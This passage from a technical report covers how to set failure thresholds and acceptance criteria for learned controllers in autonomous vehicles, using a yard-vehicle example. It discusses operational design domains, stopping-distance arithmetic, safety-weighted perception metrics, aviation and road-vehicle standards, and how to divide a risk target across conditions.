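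One linking rule might limit the speed to 8 m/s on wet ground once the tread falls below 4 mm.

The last two rows are easy to forget. The usual definition for road vehicles, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and features of the traffic and road. The aviation regulator EASA uses a similar definition for machine-learned components, quoted in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). Both include the phrase "including but not limited to", which leaves room for the state of the machine, but developers who consider only the named items will describe only its surroundings.

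The machine's state can change its stopping distance as much as the weather can. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list factors that can weaken a vehicle's braking, including overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres, worn brakes, damaged actuators, shallow tread and high tyre pressure. Some of these change within minutes. They also warn against relying on average road conditions, because an emergency stop depends on the grip under each tyre along its own path.

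Operating conditions can worsen the model's errors or reduce the error that the vehicle can tolerate. Low sun is a triggering condition that makes the yard vehicle's model detect people late but doesn't change the stopping distance. Worn tyres don't affect the model but reduce the delay that the vehicle can tolerate. Rain can do both, since drops on the lens may delay a detection just when the vehicle needs more room to stop. Developers who study the model's errors and the vehicle's braking separately will underestimate the danger of rain.

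*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that engineers can define an ODD by position, speed and weather, while a learned component may need limits on the range and distribution of its input data, and that these two sets of limits do not always match. For example, the yard's ODD permits rain at night under floodlights. If the training images show rain only by day, the vehicle could be inside its ODD while the model receives images unlike any in its training set.

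### Deriving conditions from recorded data

Experts usually write the ODD early in development, but they may not know how parameters such as visibility, wind and landing speed depend on one another. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive it afterwards from recorded operations. Each recorded condition *x*ᵢ becomes an anchor point with an affinity function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that point and falls smoothly towards 0 with distance. The affinity of any new condition *x* combines them all:

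α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

A condition *x* belongs to the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. The developers set the threshold using held-out records so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of genuine conditions, such as 10 percent.

A simpler method would be to draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records, but it can include conditions unlike any in the records. Suppose drivers in the yard have driven at up to 10 m/s on dry ground but always slowed to 4 m/s or less when there was any water. The convex hull would include 7 m/s on half-wet ground, which nobody has ever driven, because that point lies between fast dry runs and slow wet ones.

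Christensen and colleagues tested their method on two experimental versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One advises pilots to climb or descend, and they used 622,110 anchor points for it. The other advises pilots to turn, and they used 385,925. More than 99 percent of the test conditions that the method accepted lay inside the known ODD. But it accepted only 59 and 46 percent of the conditions that belonged there, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. In another test, they excluded a region from the domain. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55 percent of held-out points from that region, compared with 4 percent for the new method and under 1 percent once the developers had supplied examples of excluded points.

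Christensen and colleagues say that the result shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If drivers in the yard often go too fast on wet ground, the ODD will include those speeds on wet ground. A derived domain is therefore useful for checking an expert's list, since it can reveal combinations of conditions that the expert forgot or that nobody has recorded. Engineers still have to work out whether the vehicle can handle those combinations.

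### How late can a detection be?

A vehicle that travels at speed *v*, begins to brake after a delay *t* and then slows at a constant rate *a* needs a stopping distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

For the yard vehicle this is 10 × 0.5 + 100/10 = 15 m on dry ground and 10 × 0.5 + 100/5 = 25 m on wet ground. If a person comes into view at distance *s*, the vehicle can tolerate a detection that is late by

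(*s* − *d*)/*v*.

With *s* = 30 m, the failure threshold is 1.5 s on dry ground and 0.5 s on wet ground. When a detection comes too late, the vehicle reaches the person at a speed of

√(*v*² − 2*a*(*s*′ − *vt*)),

where *s*′ is the distance at which it detects them. For a detection at 20 m on wet ground, this gives √(100 − 5 × 15) = 5 m/s, the impact speed in the earlier example.

The next table adds the state of the machine, assuming that hot brakes limit deceleration to 4 m/s² and that worn tyres reduce deceleration on wet ground to 2 m/s².

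| Condition | Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Tolerable lateness for a person in view at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, machine in good order | 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 15 m | 1.5 s |
| Dry, hot brakes | 10 m/s | 4 m/s² | 17.5 m | 1.25 s |
| Wet, machine in good order | 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 25 m | 0.5 s |
| Wet, hot brakes | 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 25 m | 0.5 s |
| Wet, worn tyres | 10 m/s | 2 m/s² | 30 m | None |
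| Wet, worn tyres | 8 m/s | 2 m/s² | 20 m | 1.25 s |

Hot brakes matter only on dry ground, because on wet ground the tyres lose their grip before the brakes reach their limit. Worn tyres reduce the tolerance to zero on wet ground. Engineers therefore cannot work out the effect of each parameter separately and add the results. The last row shows why there is a rule about tread. Slowing by 2 m/s restores a tolerance of 1.25 s, which is more than the vehicle has at full speed on wet ground with good tyres.

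The effect of a slope also depends on grip. If the yard had a downhill gradient of 5 percent, gravity would reduce the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². That would add about 1 m to the stopping distance on dry ground and about 5 m on wet ground.

### Braking for an obstacle that is not there

A developer could reduce late detections by making the model report an obstacle at the slightest sign of one, but the vehicle would then brake for shadows and puddles. To find out when false braking is hazardous, engineers can use the following-distance formula that Koopman and colleagues examine. It comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules in mathematical form from the Intel company Mobileye. If the follower does not accelerate before it brakes, the smallest safe gap is

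*v*ᵣρ + *v*ᵣ²/(2*a*ᵣ) − *v*_f²/(2*a*_f),

where *v*ᵣ and *a*ᵣ are the speed and deceleration of the rear vehicle, ρ is its reaction time, and *v*_f and *a*_f belong to the vehicle in front.

Suppose a truck follows the yard vehicle at 10 m/s, brakes equally well and has a driver who reacts after 1 s. The two braking distances are equal, so the gap must be at least the 10 m that the truck covers before its driver reacts. With a gap of 12 m, the truck stops 2 m short, but with a gap of 8 m, it hits the stationary yard vehicle at about 4.5 m/s.

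Wet ground does not change this result if both vehicles lose the same amount of grip. But if the truck's worn tyres limit its braking to 2 m/s² on wet ground while the yard vehicle can brake at 2.5 m/s², the smallest safe gap rises to 15 m.

A false detection may also end before the yard vehicle has stopped. If the truck driver copies the yard vehicle's braking one second later, the gap shrinks by one metre for every 1 m/s of speed that the yard vehicle loses. With a gap of 8 m, the yard vehicle can therefore lose just under 8 m/s without a collision, which takes 1.6 s of braking on dry ground and 3.2 s on wet ground. Wet ground lengthens the threshold for false braking but shortens the threshold for late detection. Each failure mode therefore needs its own thresholds, because a single table of "difficult conditions" would not show this difference.

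Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can allow collisions because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose the front vehicle brakes at 2.5 m/s² and the rear one, after a one-second delay, brakes at 5 m/s². Both need 20 m to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear vehicle gets 2.5 m closer to the front one before their speeds match at 2 s, so they collide if they start less than 2.5 m apart. Koopman and colleagues add a check for such cases.

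Developers often suppress false detections by having the controller act only when several images agree, as in Pai's taxiing system. At ten images a second, waiting for two more images adds a delay of 0.2 s. That is well within the yard vehicle's tolerance on dry ground, but on wet ground it uses up two fifths of the tolerance for a person at 30 m.

### How finely should conditions be divided?

A single threshold for the whole operational design domain (ODD) would have to cover the worst case. Koopman and colleagues calculate safe gaps for a car following another at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when the car in front brakes at up to 1 g. A follower that can brake at 0.6 g or more needs about 40 m. A follower on ice that can brake at only 0.05 g needs about 695 m, which is too long a gap to require on a dry summer road.

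They propose dividing the ODD into "micro-ODDs", each with its own bounds and its own worst case. Engineers can then prove that a following distance is safe within those bounds, although the vehicle may still be wrong about which micro-ODD it is in. They suggest splitting a region only if the split would permit a substantially shorter safe distance in a common situation and the vehicle can observe the difference, for instance by braking now and then to check how well its brakes work. Conditions should also stay stable long enough for the micro-ODD to be useful, and the vehicle should switch to a more cautious one before an expected change, such as reaching a bridge in near-freezing weather.

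By these criteria, the yard needs separate entries for dry and wet ground, because the tolerance falls from 1.5 s on dry ground to 0.5 s on wet ground and a rain sensor can usually distinguish the two. If the sensor is unreliable, the wet threshold has to apply on dry ground too. Light and heavy rain need separate entries only if braking or detection differs noticeably between them.

Dividing the conditions more finely also requires more test runs. Five parameters with four bands each produce 1,024 combinations, and 10,000 runs spread evenly would give each one fewer than ten. Engineers can merge combinations that have nearly the same threshold, such as hot and cool brakes on wet ground, but they must apply the strictest threshold in the group to all of it. They must also check that the model's error rate is similar across the group, since two conditions with the same stopping distance can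 differ greatly in how well the camera works.

### Narrowing the domain after a failed test

When a controller fails in some condition, its developers can improve it or remove the condition from the ODD. Senczyszyn and colleagues measured how often their drone avoided an obstacle at five wind speeds:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
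| 18 m/s | 40% |

They concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles that do not vary in size, and proposed further training in wind to allow wider use. This is a reasonable way to set a limit, because wind speed is measurable, the results get steadily worse as it rises, and there is a physical reason for this. The evidence for the limit is thin, though, because a 95 percent success rate means one failure in every 20 runs, and all the runs were simulated.

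Narrowing the ODD becomes an abuse when developers remove whichever conditions happened to contain failures. Suppose the yard vehicle fails in 2 percent of runs in every one of 20 conditions, and testers perform 50 runs in each. The chance that a condition shows no failures is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent, so about seven of the 20 will show none by luck. If the developers delete the other 13 from the ODD, they can present about 350 runs without a failure, even though the vehicle still fails in 2 percent of runs in the conditions that remain.

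An assessor can guard against this by asking for the ODD and the division into conditions before testing starts, and for a record of every later change. If the developers do remove a condition, they should give a physical reason and repeat the tests in the remaining domain with new runs, including some close to the new boundary. They should also test neighbouring conditions that share the cause of the failure, because a model that fails in drizzle due to reflections may also fail on a freshly washed yard in sunshine.

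The operator must also be able to keep the vehicle within the narrower domain. If the yard vehicle may no longer drive on wet ground, somebody has to stop it when rain begins, and it needs a way to detect that it has left its ODD. It will be driving on wet ground until it stops, so an ODD that excludes rain still requires evidence that the vehicle can stop safely in the first minutes of a shower.

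### Weighting perception errors by their consequences

Braking calculations suit a case with one vehicle and one person, but developers who compare perception models on thousands of recorded street scenes need an automatic way to tell which errors matter. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), combines missed and false detections over a range of confidence settings and does not account for where they occur. A model that always reports a phantom car directly ahead gets roughly the same mAP as one that always reports it 30 m behind.

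Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, judged errors by their effect on a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the vehicle's path. They trained a neural network to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, given the objects around it. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), compares the network's predictions for the true objects *o*\* with its predictions for the detected objects *ô*:

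PKL = sum over future times *t* of D_KL( *p*(*x*ₜ | *o*\*) ‖ *p*(*x*ₜ | *ô*) )

Here *p*(*x*ₜ) is the predicted probability of each position, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A perfect detector scores zero.

Philion and colleagues used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. When they deleted nearby or fast cars from the detections, PKL rose, but the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size and heading, hardly changed. They also showed online workers pairs of flawed detections that PKL and NDS ranked differently, and asked which was more dangerous. Of the 730 responses, 79 percent matched PKL's ranking. Some of the workers' comments suggest that they had misunderstood the task.

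PKL depends heavily on its planner. It assumes that a network trained on recorded trajectories plans well, and that other road users do not react within the few seconds it covers. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) notes that the planner is not given the route, so at a junction it cannot determine whether the car should turn left or right. PKL also measures a change of plan rather than harm, so an error that makes the car needlessly cautious may score as badly as one that leads to a crash. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which measures the change in a planner's cost instead, reports serious errors that PKL missed.

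Simulated driving is a stricter test of a detection score than people's opinions are. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran 16 detectors in a simulated car and compared their scores with the number of collisions. The correlation with collisions was 0.90 for ordinary average precision but only 0.77 for a planner-based measure, the average displacement of the planned path. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the correlation for average precision to 0.955. They used a single planner and did not test PKL itself, but their result gives reason not to assume that a planner-based score tracks safety more closely.

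*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which mAP had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate, while a modified NDS reached 0.925. The modified score penalises a detector for placing an object farther away than it is, or for failing to cover the side that faces the car, because either error can make the car brake too late. These correlations show which scores rank detectors well on average, but they do not give a failure threshold for any particular condition.

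Later metrics do without a planner. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, score object detection and lane detection together. For each object they calculate a criticality *C* between 0 and 1, mainly from the time to collision, and a severity *I* from statistical models of injuries in real accidents. The object score is

*S*_obj = 1 − (16*w*₀ + 4*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)/(16*c*₀ + 4*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …),

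where the *c* are the criticalities and each *w* is a criticality multiplied by its severity. The factors 16 and 4 make the worst cases dominate, so that many good detections cannot hide one dangerous miss. A separate lane score covers the range and sideways accuracy of lane detection. The final score leans towards the worse of the two and falls further if a missed object lies inside a wrongly detected lane.

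Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated accident scenarios from the DeepAccident dataset, with statistical sensor models instead of real detectors. In one scenario, the simulated detector misses a car approaching a junction from the left. EPSM's object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the collision nears, while the F1 score, an average of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The example shows that EPSM penalizes missing an object that matters for safety, but not that it predicts accidents with real detectors.

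EPSM uses fixed assumptions about how much time a vehicle needs instead of a planner. Criticality is 0.5 at 2.5 s before a collision, whatever the surface. If the yard vehicle fails to detect a parked forklift 20 m ahead, 2 s away, the forklift's criticality is about 0.82 on both dry and wet ground, although the vehicle could still stop only on dry ground. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) describes an older metric that handles this better. Its look-ahead time is 1.1 times the braking time, which is calculated from a deceleration that depends on the weather. For the yard vehicle, that would be 2.2 s on dry ground and 4.4 s on wet ground.

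Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units. For a stationary object at distance *R*, a vehicle with reaction time *t* must brake at

*a* = *v*²/(2(*R* − *vt*)).

For a missed object, their metric is the highest deceleration the vehicle would have needed at any moment during the miss. For a phantom, it is the average deceleration multiplied by the time the phantom lasts, which gives the speed lost. Another metric measures the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear.

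On nuScenes and a second public dataset, Argoverse 2, between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues had chosen for critical errors. The metrics also ranked some detectors in the opposite order from a simple error count. One system produced fewer phantom cars on nuScenes than another (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and added up to more unnecessary braking (60,242 m/s against 39,955 m/s).

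The metrics need no planner, but they assume constant motion and a reaction time of 0.3 s. They also include too many objects, because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes. About 90 percent of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the recorded car's path. Because the recorded car never brakes for the phantom object, the calculated loss of speed can become physically impossible, reaching 200 m/s in one case. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying safety.

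The required deceleration would work well for the yard vehicle if it were divided by the deceleration available in each condition. If the vehicle detects a person at 20 m, stopping in time requires 100/(2 × 15) = 3.3 m/s². Kaul and colleagues would call this moderate, since their critical range starts at 4 m/s². The ratio is 0.67 on dry ground and 1.33 on wet ground, and a ratio above 1 means the vehicle cannot stop in time.

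## What regulators and standards accept, and how to divide a risk target

A failure threshold is the point at which an error makes the vehicle unsafe in a given condition. No developer can promise that a learned controller will never cross it, so approval also requires an acceptance criterion, which sets the rate or kind of failure allowed. Aviation regulators have published the most explicit figures.

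### Severity and probability in aviation

Under the FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, *AC 25.1309-1B*, engineers grade each failure condition by its effects. The worse the effects, the less often the condition may occur.

| Class | Typical worst effect | Verbal limit | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
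| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Applicants need not calculate a figure for minor conditions. For the others, the FAA treats the numbers as orders of magnitude and may accept a result up to two or three times over the limit. It treats a good result as some evidence of safety, which may not be enough. EASA's *Certification Specifications, Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material for Large Rotorcraft* (2024) uses the same wording for the limits on major, hazardous and catastrophic conditions, and helicopter engineers use the same powers of ten.

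The strictest limit, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure condition, came from dividing a larger one. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older advisory text from European regulators, explains that they began with an allowable risk of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all the system failures that could prevent a safe landing. Nobody could check that total until every system on the aircraft had been analyzed numerically, so the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about 100 such failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them.

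In addition to the probability requirement, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, and applicants have to assume that single failures will happen, however unlikely they are. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, for example where the failure would be catastrophic only in extremely rare operating conditions.

### Why the figures suit hardware better than trained models

These limits suit hardware because engineers can count its random failures. Software has a development assurance level instead of a failure rate. EASA explains in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024) that the probability calculation for an ordinary digital function therefore covers only the computer and the data that reach it.

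A missed detection does not fit well into either category, failure or error. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, and reserves "error" for mistakes by crew, maintenance staff or developers. A model that misses a person in low sun still works as it did before, and its developers may not have made an identifiable mistake. EASA deals with this by asking applicants to list the learned component's failure modes and, where the safety assessment needs numbers, to estimate the probability of each from the component's measured performance.

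The rule on single failures also makes the requirements for backup models stricter. The FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Two networks trained on the same images may well miss the same person, so a second network does not automatically protect against the first one's failures. EASA wants applicants to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated.

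### EASA's nine steps from errors to requirements

Issue 02 gives an example of how an applicant might get from a model's test results to safety requirements. The steps below are EASA's, and the yard-vehicle figures are illustrative.

1. *Describe the inputs, the outputs and the surrounding software.* Camera images go into the model, positions of people come out, and a conventional program decides when to brake.
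2. *List the failure modes.* These include late, missing and frozen detections.
3. *Choose metrics and set provisional thresholds.* One suitable metric is the share of encounters in which a detection comes more than 0.5 s late, which is the tolerance on wet ground for a person in view at 30 m.
4. *Translate the metrics into probabilities of the failure modes.* Three such delays in 100,000 recorded encounters would give 3 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter.
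5. *Estimate how much worse the model may do on new data, and set a margin.* The developers allow another 2 × 10⁻⁵.
6. *Recalculate the probabilities with the margin.* The estimate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵.
7. *Work out what the later processing does to them.* A program that tracks people from image to image may bridge some of the gaps.
8. *Find out where the errors are unusually large.* If they gather in one part of the operational design domain, the developers can change the design or restrict operation there.
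9. *Write the safety requirements.*

Steps 5 and 6 rest on a simple relation. If *E*ᵢₙ is the error on the data used in development and *E*ₒᵤₜ the expected error on new data, then

*E*ₒᵤₜ ≤ *E*ᵢₙ + generalisation gap.

EASA suggests defining *E*ᵢₙ by a quantity that reflects the hazard, so that *E*ₒᵤₜ gives some information about safety in operation. Mathematical bounds on the gap between the two can be so wide that the margin takes up the whole target. The developers must then constrain the training to get a tighter bound, or change the system around the model.

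Step 7 is easy to get wrong because consecutive images are nearly identical, so a model that misses someone in one image will often miss them in the next. Suppose the yard vehicle's model misses a person in 1 percent of images and processes ten images a second. A detection is more than 0.5 s late only if the model misses the person six times in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability would be 0.01⁶, or 10⁻¹². But if one person in 10,000 wears clothing that the model cannot pick out until the vehicle is 20 m away, the failure rate on wet ground is at least 10⁻⁴, a hundred million times higher.

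EASA warns that the errors calculated by this method are averages, and acknowledges that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is still a subject for research. Step 8 is the most useful of the nine steps for failures that depend on context, because it is the only one in which developers look beyond the average error.

### Limits on criticality, and the rules still in draft

Even if an applicant completes all nine steps, EASA will at first reject any learned component that contains items at development assurance level A or B, which cover the most critical functions, because operators have little experience with such components and some of the demanding objectives lack an agreed method of compliance. EASA also forbids lowering the level of any item inside a learned component. The highest level it will initially accept is C, which normally applies to functions whose worst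 failure is major. A collision that killed one person on the ground would be hazardous on the aviation scale, which normally requires level B. EASA would therefore reject an aircraft version of the yard vehicle that relied on a learned model alone to prevent such collisions.

The industry standard now in preparation has a similar upper limit. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, gives this limit as level C for airborne equipment in the first issue. For air traffic systems on the ground, the draft allows software assurance level 2, which EASA excludes. The draft covers only models trained by supervised learning and then frozen, so it excludes policies produced by reinforcement learning.

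The presentation equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It also describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The two statements are consistent only if "correct" means meeting the agreed thresholds, since no perception model is right about every image.

The committee had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first ballot brought in about 1,800 comments, but it was still a draft in late October. EUROCAE expects a report on how reinforcement learning fits the standard in June 2027.

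EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general specifications on trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. The agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow learning during operation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation.

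In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human is remote or absent. Comments were due by 12 August, and in early December EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still described the document as a proposal. Developers of a trained policy therefore have only draft European guidance.

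The FAA has started from individual projects instead. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function so that they could work out what evidence a learned component needs without much risk to a flight. They agreed on a method of compliance for that one function. The agreement is a useful precedent for the kinds of evidence needed, but a poor guide to acceptable failure rates for braking, because the pilot decides whether to take the network's advice.

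### Road vehicles

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO 26262 gives targets for random hardware failures that are similar to those in aviation, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ violations per hour of a safety goal at ASIL D, the strictest level. It gives no numerical target for software, so engineers rely on a rigorous development process instead.

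Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. The manufacturer must set and justify its own acceptance criterion, then derive a validation target from it, such as a distance to drive without a hazardous event.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components. Developers derive safety requirements for the model and its data, and argue that the remaining weaknesses in the model's output are acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the whole vehicle and requires an assurance case and an independent assessment of it. Neither sets a universal pass mark, and a manufacturer that follows all four documents still has to choose its own.

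Regulators have been more specific about behaviour. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping and prohibits collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It gives a formula for the case in which a slower vehicle cuts in. Provided the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s, the system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of intrusion is more than

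*v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the difference in speed. At 10 m/s, this comes to about 1.2 s. A collision after a later cut-in does not break this requirement. The rule is a failure threshold that depends on the situation, although the 6 m/s² in it assumes good grip. The same UN forum has drafted a wider regulation for automated driving systems of all kinds, built around the manufacturer's safety case and safety management system.

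The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, also gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for existing road transport. It lets manufacturers use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk.

### Three tests of acceptable risk

The simplest test is a fixed maximum rate, such as 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for a hazardous condition. Developers know the figure in advance and can divide it among components. But a fixed rate gives them no reason to do better once they have met it, and it can look more precise than the rough assumptions behind it, such as the assumption of 100 failure conditions.

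Another test compares the new system with what it replaces. EASA wants the risk from a learned component to be no higher than that of an equivalent traditional system, and EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The comparison makes sense to the public, but the result depends on what the system is compared with. The average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so a vehicle could drive better than average and still worse than most sober people. UN Regulation No. 157 avoids this problem by using a competent and careful driver as its model. Many perception tasks have no traditional system to compare with.

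British workplace law uses a third test. Employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which in practice means adding safety measures until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The FAA similarly requires designers to eliminate certain hidden failures "to the extent practical", whatever their calculated probability. The rule covers failures that stay hidden and could later combine with others into a hazardous or catastrophic condition.

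This test could change the yard vehicle's design even if its failure rate were already within the agreed limit. Slowing to 8 m/s on wet ground would shorten the stopping distance from 25 m to 16.8 m. For a person in view at 30 m, the tolerable delay would rise from 0.5 s to 1.65 s. Driving would take a quarter longer when the yard is wet, but an operator would need a good reason to reject the lower speed.

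If the only test is whether reducing a risk is practicable, a high risk can be accepted because reducing it costs too much. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore treats a risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers in ordinary circumstances. A sensible scheme for the yard would use all three tests. It would set a fixed limit on risk, require the controller to be at least as safe as human drivers, and require the removal of failures that cost little to avoid.

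### Dividing the yard vehicle's target

In this example, the operator and the assessor agree on a target of 2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per obstacle encounter, or one in 50,000. A failure here means the vehicle does not stop in time because the learned controller detected the obstacle late or not at all. Worn brakes, broken wiring and false braking have separate allowances.

With 20 encounters a day and 250 working days a year, one vehicle would have 5,000 encounters a year. At the target rate, it would fail once in ten years, and a fleet of ten would have about one failure a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of the obstacles are people and how fast the vehicle is still moving when it reaches them.

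The comparison with aviation depends on the unit. If the vehicle works eight hours a day, the target equals 5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is 500 times the aviation limit for a hazardous condition. That rate would be hard to defend if every failure seriously injured someone, but easier to defend if most failures only damaged pallets.

Let *p*ᵢ be the share of encounters that take place in condition *i*, and λᵢ the highest failure rate allowed there. The limits meet the overall target *T* if

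*p*₁λ₁ + *p*₂λ₂ + … + *p*ₙλₙ ≤ *T*.

Giving each of the *n* conditions an equal share of the target leads to

λᵢ = *T*/(*np*ᵢ).

In this yard, 90 percent of encounters take place on dry ground and 10 percent on wet.

| Ground | Share of encounters | Share of the target | Limit per encounter on that ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵/0.9 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Wet | 10% | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵/0.1 = 10⁻⁴ |

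The equal split allows the same number of failures on each surface over the year, but it makes each wet encounter up to nine times as risky as a dry one. The parties could instead apply 2 × 10⁻⁵ to both surfaces, which would protect people equally in any weather. They prefer the looser wet limit because the vehicle can tolerate much less delay on wet ground and a strict limit for a rare condition takes far longer to demonstrate by testing. These practical reasons might not convince someone who works outdoors mostly in the rain.

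Even the looser limit is hard to meet. The model in the earlier example, which detects people one second late in 8 of every 1,000 encounters, would meet the dry limit with no failures but exceed the wet limit by a factor of 80. If clothing hid one person in 10,000 until the vehicle was 20 m away, that alone would use up the entire wet allowance.

The limits also depend on the weather staying as expected. If one encounter in five were on wet ground, as in the earlier example, a controller that exactly met both limits would fail in 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, almost 50% more than the target allows. The assessor should therefore record the assumed mix of ground conditions along with the limits.

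Equal shares also give very rare conditions absurdly loose limits. If there are ten conditions and one accounts for 0.1 percent of encounters, that condition would get a limit of 2 × 10⁻³, or one failure in 500. The parties could solve this by ruling that no condition may have a limit looser than 10⁻⁴ and keeping the unused part of the target as a reserve.

### Can a good average excuse a concentrated failure?

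A controller that fails in 5 × 10⁻⁶ of dry encounters and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of wet ones has an average failure rate of 1.95 × 10⁻⁵. It meets the overall target but exceeds the wet limit, so dividing the target by surface exposes a problem that the average hides. Dividing by surface does not reveal every cluster of failures, though. A controller could fail only with workers in dark overalls, who make up 1 percent of encounters on either surface, and fail to avoid them in 5 × 10⁻⁴ of those encounters. Its average would be 5 × 10⁻⁶, a quarter of the overall target, and it would meet both surface limits, but workers in dark overalls would face 25 times the target rate.

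There is a strong argument for accepting this controller if it hits fewer people than human drivers did, both overall and among workers in dark overalls. Rejecting it would then leave everyone worse off, including the workers it serves worst. But if human drivers saw dark overalls more reliably, the controller would make other workers safer while putting this group at greater risk, and a lower average could not justify that.

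The argument also leaves out repeated exposure of the same person. A fleet of ten vehicles has 50,000 encounters a year, and 500 of them involve someone in dark overalls. If that is always the same night-shift worker, that worker can expect a collision every four years. Random hardware failures would spread the risk over everyone in the yard, but a trained model can fail again whenever the same person crosses the same spot in the same light.

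Reflective vests would probably prevent most of these collisions for very little money, so the operator has to provide them under the test of reasonable practicability, even if the fleet's risk is already far below its target.

US medical-device regulation offers a precedent for setting accuracy requirements by range as well as on average. Section 862.1355 of Title 21 of the federal code, which covers glucose sensors that can feed automated insulin pumps, sets separate accuracy limits for low, normal and high readings. For readings below 70 mg/dL, for instance, manufacturers must show with 95 percent confidence that more than 85 percent are within 15 mg/dL of a blood measurement. No reading may be below 70 when the true value is above 180, or above 180 when the true value is below 70. Accuracy on other readings cannot make up for either error. The second could lead a pump to give insulin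 to someone whose glucose is already dangerously low. The rules apply whether or not the sensor uses a trained model.

Assessors cannot check every possible group of people or test every combination of operating conditions. The parties should therefore name the conditions and the groups before testing, and the groups should include, first, people who contrast poorly with the background. If a cluster of failures turns up later, the parties should run new tests and, if it persists, agree on a remedy or a restriction.

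### Which failures are easier to accept

Two controllers with the same failure rate can do very different amounts of harm. The FAA's principles of fail-safe design include limits on the effect of a failure, a warning when one occurs, procedures for responding to it, and separation between parts so that one failure does not cause another. These principles apply fairly directly to learned controllers.

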